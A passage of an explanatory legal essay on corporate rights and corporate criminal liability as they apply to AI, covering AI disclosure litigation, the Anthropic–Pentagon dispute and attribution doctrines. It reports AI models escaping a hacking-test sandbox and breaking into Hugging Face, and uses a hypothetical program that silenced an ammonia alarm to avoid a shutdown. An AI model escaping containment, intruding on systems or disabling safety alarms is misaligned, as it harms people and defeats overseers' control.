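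Companies also lack "personal privacy" under the federal freedom of information statute. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T's competitors had asked the FCC for documents from an investigation into whether the company had overcharged a programme for schools. The statute exempts law enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that "personal" must cover corporations because the statute defines "person" to include them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that an adjective can mean something different from its noun, as with "crabbed" and "crab". A separate exemption protects trade secrets, so the ruling mainly exposes documents that are embarrassing but not commercially valuable. If an AI company reports a safety failure to a federal regulator, a journalist may later be able to obtain the report.

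### The European approach

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, is more explicit about companies. Its guarantee of property protects "every natural or legal person". The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the convention, held in *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990) that freedom of expression covers companies. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it held that a company's offices can count as its "home", after French inspectors took documents from construction firms without a judge's authorisation. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay almost €1.9 billion over its treatment of the oil company Yukos. Yukos no longer existed, so the court directed the money to the company's former shareholders.

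European companies have part of the privilege against self-incrimination, which American companies lack. Under *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a decision of the European Union's court, a company under investigation for breaking competition law has to hand over documents and answer questions of fact, but regulators cannot make it admit that it broke the law. The difference is small for AI logs, because they are documents and the company has to hand them over.

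### Speech as a defence to AI regulation

In 2024, California passed AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued the state in December 2025, just before the first deadline. It argued that the law forces it to speak and that publishing the details would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which are a form of property. But *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, though an illustrator might learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it.

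A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. California can enforce the law against xAI until the court rules.

The case is likely to depend on what kind of statement the law requires. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have been able to make businesses publish factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell much more easily than they can make anyone express an opinion. California says its law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined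 terms such as hate speech and disinformation. A list of data sources looks more like the ingredients on a food packet, which should help the state. But the same court has also treated some factual disclosures differently from others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the court let California require companies to disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

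Laws about what software does to its users raise a harder problem. In August 2026, a federal judge refused a request by Google, Meta and TikTok to block a California law restricting personalised social media feeds. The judge found that the companies had not shown that the law infringed their freedom of speech, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

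*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same problem for chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character from a television series. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the service, its founders and Google. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive speech whether a person or a machine produces it. Like Powell in *Bellotti*, it relied on the rights of listeners, and it did not claim that the chatbot had rights.

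In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had compared its service to video games and other media that courts protect without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that an algorithm's choices might lose constitutional protection if no human had decided what it should express.

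Most of the claims went forward, but no jury heard them. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts need not follow. It also leaves developers with an awkward choice. Arguing that nobody decided what a model would say makes it harder to describe its output as their speech, but arguing that the output expresses their own editorial judgment lets claimants argue that they are responsible for the harm it causes.

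Some defenders of AI companies avoid the difficulty by treating the design of a model, rather than each of its answers, as the protected expression. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) made this argument for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a lawsuit over what Anthropic would let the American military do with its models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said its models were not reliable enough for autonomous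 weapons, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it still refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March his department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

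Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Trial court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and one designation | The parallel designation |
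| Whose sabotage the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If Anthropic showed all three, the government had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was over a contract and involved no speech.

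Lin found that the evidence suggested the opposite. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement had reached the newspapers. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation included a complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Lin also thought it odd that Hegseth had threatened, days earlier, to treat the company as essential to national security.

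According to the memorandum, Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model first. Lin agreed that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but the department had gone much further than declining to buy from Anthropic.

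She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic's side before damaging the company's reputation and barring it from public contracts. One precedent she used, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), concerned a law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers, after which nobody was allowed to sell them alcohol. The Constitution protects a company's good name, even though a company has no "personal privacy" under the freedom of information statute.

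The Washington court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. In September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about a military operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The court rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had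 acted over Anthropic's refusal of a term the department considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

The courts considered some of the same incidents. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. She also found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

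The two results are compatible because the Washington court was reviewing a narrower measure under a broader statute. The courts' accounts of the department's motive are harder to reconcile. The timing partly supports the government's account, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But the department complained about the press in its own memorandum, and a dispute over a contract term does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from buying Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

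Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed smaller panels' rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

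Neither court doubted that a company can bring a claim for retaliation. The leading precedent on government contractors, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), involved a man who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and said he lost his contract for criticising its officials. Anthropic claimed the same protection, and the Washington court rejected the claim for a reason that would also have defeated the haulier if he had lost the work for refusing a term of the contract. Lin did not need to decide whether the design of an AI model is itself speech, because Amodei's public statements on the company's behalf were ordinary speech.

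### Rights without punishment?

Many people find it unfair that companies claim the rights of persons but cannot be sent to prison. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a version of this complaint in her *Hobby Lobby* dissent. She observed that people who form a company separate themselves from its debts, and asked why that separation should disappear when they want the company to share their religious beliefs. The pedestrian injured by one of Carlton's taxis could not hold the company's owner liable for its debt, yet the Court let Hobby Lobby's owners assert their religious beliefs through their company.

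Defenders of corporate rights reply that taking those rights away would mostly hurt human beings. When Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, an incorporated civil rights organisation, its members risked losing their jobs or worse. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let the organisation refuse on their behalf. Most newspapers belong to companies, so a government that could censor companies could censor most of the press. If the state could take a company's property without paying for it, the loss would fall on shareholders, including people saving for a pension.

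This reply is strong for rights that stop governments from censoring, confiscating or retaliating. Anthropic's case is a good example, whichever court was right about the facts. The case also suggests that companies are more exposed to punishment than the complaint implies. The government announced the measures on social media without charging the company with anything, and Anthropic estimated that they would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect.

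The reply is weaker when a company uses a right to avoid paying for the harm its business does to other people. If a court held that everything a chatbot produces is fully protected speech, a family like Garcia's might recover nothing, however carelessly the company had built the chatbot. Limited liability already leaves some victims unpaid because the company has too little money, and a broad speech defence could leave victims unpaid even when the company could afford to compensate them.

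Abolishing corporate rights would not solve the first of these problems. The cold-storage company's neighbours would still have $10 million to share even if the company lost its freedom of speech. Corporate rights also do not prevent most safety rules. A law against letting an AI agent switch off a gas alarm regulates what the company does with its equipment, so the First Amendment gives the company no serious defence.

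## How can a company be guilty of a crime, and does an AI's act count as the company's?

To convict a company of most crimes, a court has to attribute someone's guilty mind to it, and countries differ on whose mind counts. The program that switched off the cold-storage company's ammonia alarm was not an employee, although it was doing a job an employee might have done.

### The American rule

In the early 1900s the New York Central railroad charged 23 cents to carry 100 pounds of sugar from New York to Detroit, and secretly gave 5 cents back to favoured customers. A federal statute banned such rebates. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000. The company objected that its fine would really punish the shareholders, who had done nothing wrong. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.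 By then, corporations did most of the country's business, and the justices saw no good reason not to attribute their agents' knowledge and purposes to them.

The rebate statute expressly treated an employee's acts as the railroad's, but federal courts later applied the same rule to crimes in general. A prosecutor has to prove that an employee or other agent committed the crime with the required state of mind, acted within the scope of his job, and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank does not matter, and the company is usually liable even if it told him not to do what he did. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. An appeals court upheld the hotel company's conviction even though the agent's manager had told him not to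 take part in the boycott.

Thomas, in *How and Why Corporations Became (and Remain) Persons Under the Criminal Law*, describes the rule as vicarious liability, borrowed from tort law and used in place of a guilty mind of the company's own. The rule is weak when knowledge is spread across employees, because there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty.

One federal appeals court dealt with this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add up what different employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The jury found the bank guilty on 31 counts. The appeals court approved the judge's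 instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

This doctrine of collective knowledge is narrower than it sounds, because the jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully. There was evidence that its staff had been flagrantly indifferent to the reporting rules. Later courts have been reluctant to infer a company's intent by combining what different employees knew. In a civil fraud case in 2010, the D.C. Circuit rejected an instruction that would have let a jury find a guilty state of mind by adding together several employees' innocent knowledge.

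### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English judges treated the acts of a much smaller group of people as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a branch of Tesco kept advertising washing powder at a reduced price after the cheap packets had run out, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those who direct the company, such as the board and the top executives to whom it delegates its powers, count as the company for this purpose.

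The identification rule, as lawyers call it, made large companies very hard to convict. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, 193 people died. The manslaughter case against its operator collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty, and the court would not combine several people's failings. The rule is easy to satisfy at a company with one director who also runs the site.

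Parliament has since widened the group. From 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable when a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability*). Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then extended this liability to any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority (Reed Smith, 2026). The section came into force on 29 June 2026 (rradar, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*) and covers the whole United Kingdom (Irwin Mitchell, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, 2026).

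Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages them. A person's job title does not settle the question. The head of all a company's shops would count as a senior manager, but one shop manager among hundreds probably still would not.

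### Offences of bad organisation

British law also has offences that a company can commit without anyone senior having a guilty mind. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences for helping others to evade tax and, from September 2025, for fraud that benefits a large organisation. Prosecutors must still show that the underlying crime took place, but nobody needs to have been convicted of it.

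Parliament eventually responded to the ferry disaster with a separate statute for deaths, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty under the Act if the way it runs its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, but a jury can consider all the managers together. Most of the companies convicted so far have been small or medium-sized, which suggests that the senior management requirement still makes complicated organisations harder to convict.

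Since 2004, Canada has had a compromise for crimes of negligence. Its courts can combine the conduct of several employees, agents or contractors, but only if the senior officer responsible also departed markedly from a reasonable standard of care.

### The ammonia leak under each rule

If the operations manager had told the program to silence the alarm, the program would have been his tool, and he and the company could be prosecuted much as if he had cut the wires. In the example, nobody told it to, so every rule is hard to apply at one of three points.

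First, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which means the program cannot be anyone's agent. Second, Mukherjee and Chang point out in *Operational Agency* (2026) that a program can perform the physical part of a crime, such as entering a protected computer, but the law does not recognise it as having a culpable mind. So even if the program counted as an employee, a court could not simply transfer its guilt to the company. Third, the humans involved may not have known enough to be guilty themselves.

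| Rule | Whose fault counts | Result for the cold-storage company |
|---|---|---|
| American federal rule | Any employee acting within the job and partly for the company | Guilty if an employee, such as the operations manager, committed a crime |
| Collective knowledge | Several employees, whose knowledge is added together | Helps to prove the company knew of the danger, but probably not that it acted recklessly |
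| Directing mind | Directors and top executives | Probably not guilty, since they never discussed the system |
| Senior manager | Anyone who runs a substantial part of the business | Guilty if the operations manager is one and committed a crime |
| British failure-to-prevent offences | Someone serving the company who commits bribery, fraud or a tax offence | Not guilty, because nobody did |
| British corporate manslaughter | Senior management, taken together | Quite possibly guilty |

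The operations manager's position is therefore crucial under two of the rules. If he knew of the risk from reading the developer's warning but stopped checking the logs anyway, a jury might find him reckless. If he never opened the manual, he was at most negligent, and many crimes require more than negligence.

Some crimes require only negligence. Ammonia is on the American government's list of extremely hazardous substances, and the Clean Air Act makes it a crime to release one negligently and thereby negligently put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A federal prosecutor would probably start with that crime. She would not need to show anything about the program's state of mind, only that the people responsible for the plant had left the program in charge of an alarm with nobody watching.

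Now suppose the company had been careful. The manager read the logs every morning and the directors had paid for independent tests, but the program still silenced the alarm at 3 a.m. No human is at fault, and the company would not be convicted under any of these rules. But if a night manager had deliberately disabled the alarm to avoid a costly shutdown, the American rule could make the company guilty of his crime, however good its training and supervision had been. The company can therefore reduce its criminal exposure by replacing the night manager with software, even if the software is no safer.

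In the closest real example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. They did charge the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang worry that blame will tend to fall in this way on the nearest human, whether or not that person had much control.

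### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The test environment was supposed to have only one link to the internet, through a piece of outside software. The models found a flaw in that software, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test. They took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models.

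A human who did this would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. But the Act generally punishes intentional access to someone else's computer, and apparently no human at OpenAI intended it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates three situations. If a user orders an AI agent to hack, the user's intent is enough. If the instructions are vague and the agent is known to be a capable hacker, the case may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, intent becomes very hard to prove.

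In the middle situation, prosecutors might rely on wilful blindness, which lets a court treat people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court set a high standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case: the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. An executive who tells her engineers to stop sending her reports of escapes might meet that standard, but the cold-storage manager who merely got bored with the logs would not.

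Cohen and colleagues suggest another route, through the part of the Act that applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that turning off safeguards on a model built to find vulnerabilities, while leaving it any path to the internet, could be reckless. But recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more harm than he expected. However, Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying, though ineptly, to keep its models out of them.

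British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. It asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to recklessly or negligently release an AI system that gains such access.

As of August 2026, no court had decided how to find intent when an AI program causes an intrusion by itself, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. An appeals court ruled that month that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts, but those agents were acting for the customers. The next developer whose AI causes an intrusion by itself will find it harder to claim that it did not expect this. In June, President Trump also ordered federal prosecutors to prioritize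 hacking cases that involve AI. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before they weaken any safeguard. This is sensible for a careful company, but companies cannot refuse to hand over incriminating documents, so the record of a careless decision would help prosecutors.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shares responsibility for a mass shooting that killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors had read the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the murders. Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on guns and ammunition and on when and where he would find the most people.

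The legal theory is aiding and abetting, which in Florida makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who carries it out. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (FOX 10 Phoenix) reports that he accepted ChatGPT is not a person, but said this did not excuse his office from asking whether OpenAI was criminally responsible.

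His prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had given the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting.

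Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. In Florida, a person who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they meant the crime to happen. A shop assistant who explains which ammunition fits which gun is guilty of murder only if he knows what the customer is planning and wants to help. Prosecutors might be able to argue from the logs that a human in ChatGPT's place must have understood what the user was planning, but they would still need a real person whose intention they could attribute to OpenAI.

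The subpoenas make sense as a search for that person. Uthmeier told reporters he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and conceded that he was not certain OpenAI was criminally liable, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The last item on his list sounds like negligence, which is not enough for aiding a murder. Better evidence might show that employees knew something about the user in advance, as they did in another case. Before an attack in British Columbia in February 2026 that killed eight people, OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and staff had considered calling the police but decided against it. Even so, knowing about a danger and failing to report it is very different from intending the crime.

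Since April, Uthmeier's office has extended the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). In June, Uthmeier also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive. At the end of September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described a probe into possible charges. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI by early December.

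In September, Uthmeier proposed a new law, which suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that companies that own, control or distribute an AI system could be criminally liable if it takes part in a crime. This would include companies with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. His office had not drafted a bill when he announced the proposal, and CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that legislators are unlikely to consider it before March 2027. The drafters will have to decide what it means for something without a guilty mind to take part in a crime, and whether a company that took every reasonable precaution has a defence.

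### Treating the program as part of the company

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed two ways to close the gap. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he borrows an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease named Otto. Otto writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories, so Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Diamantis argues that a company's software can similarly be part of the company's mind. If a company relies on a system to store information and make decisions, he thinks courts should sometimes treat the company as knowing what the system stores and intending what it decides.

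Under this approach, a jury could conclude that the cold-storage company knew of the leak and chose to ignore it, because the program had calculated the cost of a shutdown before it dismissed the reading. But the log does not establish what the program "believed". It may have mistaken the reading for a fault, in which case there was no knowledge to attribute to the company. The theory also needs firm limits, because a large company stores vast amounts of data that no person or program ever consults, and it would be absurd to say that the company knows all of it.

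Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee, for purposes of liability, if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Existing rules about employees would then apply. This would remove the liability advantage a company gets from replacing an employee with software. Judges also already know how to determine who controls a worker and who profits from the work.

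The cold-storage company controlled what the program could touch and saved money by using it, so it looks like the employer. The developer controlled the program's training and updates and earned a licence fee, so it may be an employer too. Having two employers is tolerable in a civil case, where a court can divide the damages between them, but in a criminal case it could lead to the conviction of a developer that did not know what its customer had connected to the program. Treating the program as an employee also doesn't establish a guilty mind. The American rule makes a company guilty of its employee's crime, so if the crime requires intent or knowledge, a court would still need some way of finding it in software, perhaps by combining the two proposals.

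Mukherjee and Chang would avoid that step. They would use a program's behaviour as evidence about the humans who shaped it. The program's objectives would help show what those people intended, what it could predict would help show what they could foresee, and its safety features would help show whether they took care. For the ammonia leak, an investigator would ask why a program with access to the alarm was instructed to avoid shutdowns but given no rule about gas. The answer might incriminate the person who set it up. If that person had behaved reasonably, the method would leave nobody to prosecute, which is a flaw only if one thinks somebody must always be guilty.

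### New crimes for old defendants

A more direct solution is to make careless deployment itself the crime. The prohibited act would then be a human decision made before the AI acted, such as connecting the program to the alarm or weakening a model's safeguards. Because employees make these decisions, prosecutors could use the ordinary attribution rules. Such a law would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion better than the hacking statute does, if the people who designed the test knew that the models might escape.

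The choice between recklessness and negligence matters. An offence that required recklessness would not cover the manager who never read the manual, and would give other managers a reason not to read theirs. A negligence offence would cover him, but might also expose engineers to prosecution for honest mistakes with a technology that nobody fully understands. Limiting the offence to gross negligence that causes death or serious injury, roughly as British manslaughter law does, would reduce that risk.

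A legislature could instead adapt the failure-to-prevent offences. These depend on a person committing a crime, such as bribery or fraud, and software commits none, so the trigger would have to be the harm. For example, a company might be guilty if an AI system under its control caused a death or broke into someone's computer, unless the company proved that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense when most of the evidence is in its own files. The cold-storage company, which did not follow the manual or read the logs, would have almost no evidence of such procedures. The developer would point to its warning, and the jury would have to decide whether a sentence in a manual is a reasonable procedure when the developer could have blocked access to gas alarms altogether.

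The main risk is that "reasonable procedures" comes to mean paperwork. Companies know roughly how to prevent bribery, by checking payments and training sales staff. The equivalent for AI agents is still being worked out, and a court could easily mistake extensive compliance records for proof that a system is safe.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered the most radical option, convicting the AI itself. They focused on what they called hard AI crimes, where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human behind it is criminally to blame. They thought punishing the system could be made coherent. The law already convicts companies, which have no minds except those the law attributes to them, and sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. A court might also treat an AI as having a guilty mind in a functional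 sense, if it gathered information and pursued its goals in ways that disregarded people's interests. Punishment might make owners more careful, since they could lose a valuable system, and might give victims official acknowledgement that they had been wronged.

Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decided against punishing AI itself. An AI would probably need some form of legal personality before a court could convict it, which might lead to claims that it should have rights as well. Condemning a program as if it were a moral agent could also confuse people about what it is and distract attention from its makers. Modest changes to the law that applies to people and companies would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. They suggested broader civil liability and new crimes of negligence for those who develop or use AI, perhaps with a designated person responsible for each system. Their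 argument is persuasive for the ammonia leak, because deleting the program would do nothing for the neighbours and its owner could license another copy the next day.

### Should companies be criminals at all?

Some scholars would abolish corporate criminal liability, with or without AI. Vikramaditya Khanna argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1996 that civil liability could now achieve nearly all the same aims at lower cost. The state can sue a company for a penalty just as it can prosecute for a fine. Criminal trials have demanding rules of proof largely because prison is such a severe punishment, and a company cannot be imprisoned. A conviction may also damage a company's reputation, but Khanna saw much of that damage as waste, because the money a company loses when customers leave does not go to the victims.

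In 2009, Albert Alschuler objected to corporate punishment on moral grounds, comparing it to two medieval English practices. Under the law of deodand, a cart or an animal that killed someone was forfeit to the Crown, as if the object were to blame. Under frankpledge, every member of a group paid if one of them committed a crime and the others failed to produce him. Alschuler thought corporate punishment was a mistake on either view, but he found frankpledge less ridiculous because it at least gave people a reason to watch one another. Convicting an AI program would be very close to a deodand, whereas convicting the company would put pressure on the engineers and managers who can supervise the program.

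Thomas answers the claim that a company cannot have a guilty mind by looking at how nineteenth-century courts dealt with it. As companies grew from small bodies with narrow charters into large, complicated businesses, judges stopped asking whether they had minds like a human being's and began asking whether they acted like organised agents with their own purposes. Thomas argues that modern company law depends on the same change, so a sceptic who rejects it must explain company law as well as criminal law. The judges also thought it unfair to punish human beings for crimes while sparing companies. On Thomas's account, the way the cold-storage company was run is a better reason to blame it than the program's supposed thoughts. The company told a machine to avoid shutdowns, gave it control of an alarm and let the checks lapse.

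Khanna's argument is harder to answer, especially for AI, because civil law can impose strict liability without finding a guilty mind. Diamantis and Thomas (2022), in *But We Haven't Got Corporate Criminal Law!*, note two replies. Jennifer Arlen argues that without the threat of prosecution, powerful companies could easily manipulate civil enforcement. Samuel Buell thinks the best case for criminal liability is that it damages a company's reputation. The reputational damage that Khanna counts as waste may therefore deter in a way that a fine cannot, at least for a developer that depends on the trust of hospitals and governments. It would have less effect on a thinly funded deployer that can close down and reopen under another name.

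Diamantis and Thomas object instead that the United States has never really tried using corporate criminal law, because the largest offenders usually negotiate a deal with prosecutors and avoid conviction. If they are right, the record is poor evidence for either side, and a better attribution rule for AI would change little unless prosecutors were willing to use it.

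## Why can a company not be imprisoned, and what is done instead?

Prison confines a person, so he cannot commit most crimes against people outside while he is there. This effect is called incapacitation. Prison also marks him as a criminal to employers and neighbours, and the prospect of it frightens others considering the same crime.

A company has no body to confine, but some of the other effects of imprisonment can be achieved without one. A court can order a company to give up a line of business, a conviction can drive away its customers, and its managers may fear both. Stigma works less well, since a company can change its name and its managers can find other jobs. The difficulty of punishing companies is old. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, records that medieval church courts excommunicated corporations until Pope Innocent IV forbade it in the thirteenth century because a corporation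 has no soul to lose.

### Three years for a bottling company

In 1988 a federal judge in Virginia sentenced a company to prison. Allegheny Bottling, which bottled Pepsi, had agreed with the local Coca-Cola bottler that neither would sell below its published prices, and a jury convicted it of price-fixing. The judge put the two companies' extra revenue at $10 million to $12 million, which he considered conservative (Doumar 1988, *United States v. Allegheny Bottling Co*). The Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, then limited a company's fine to $1 million.

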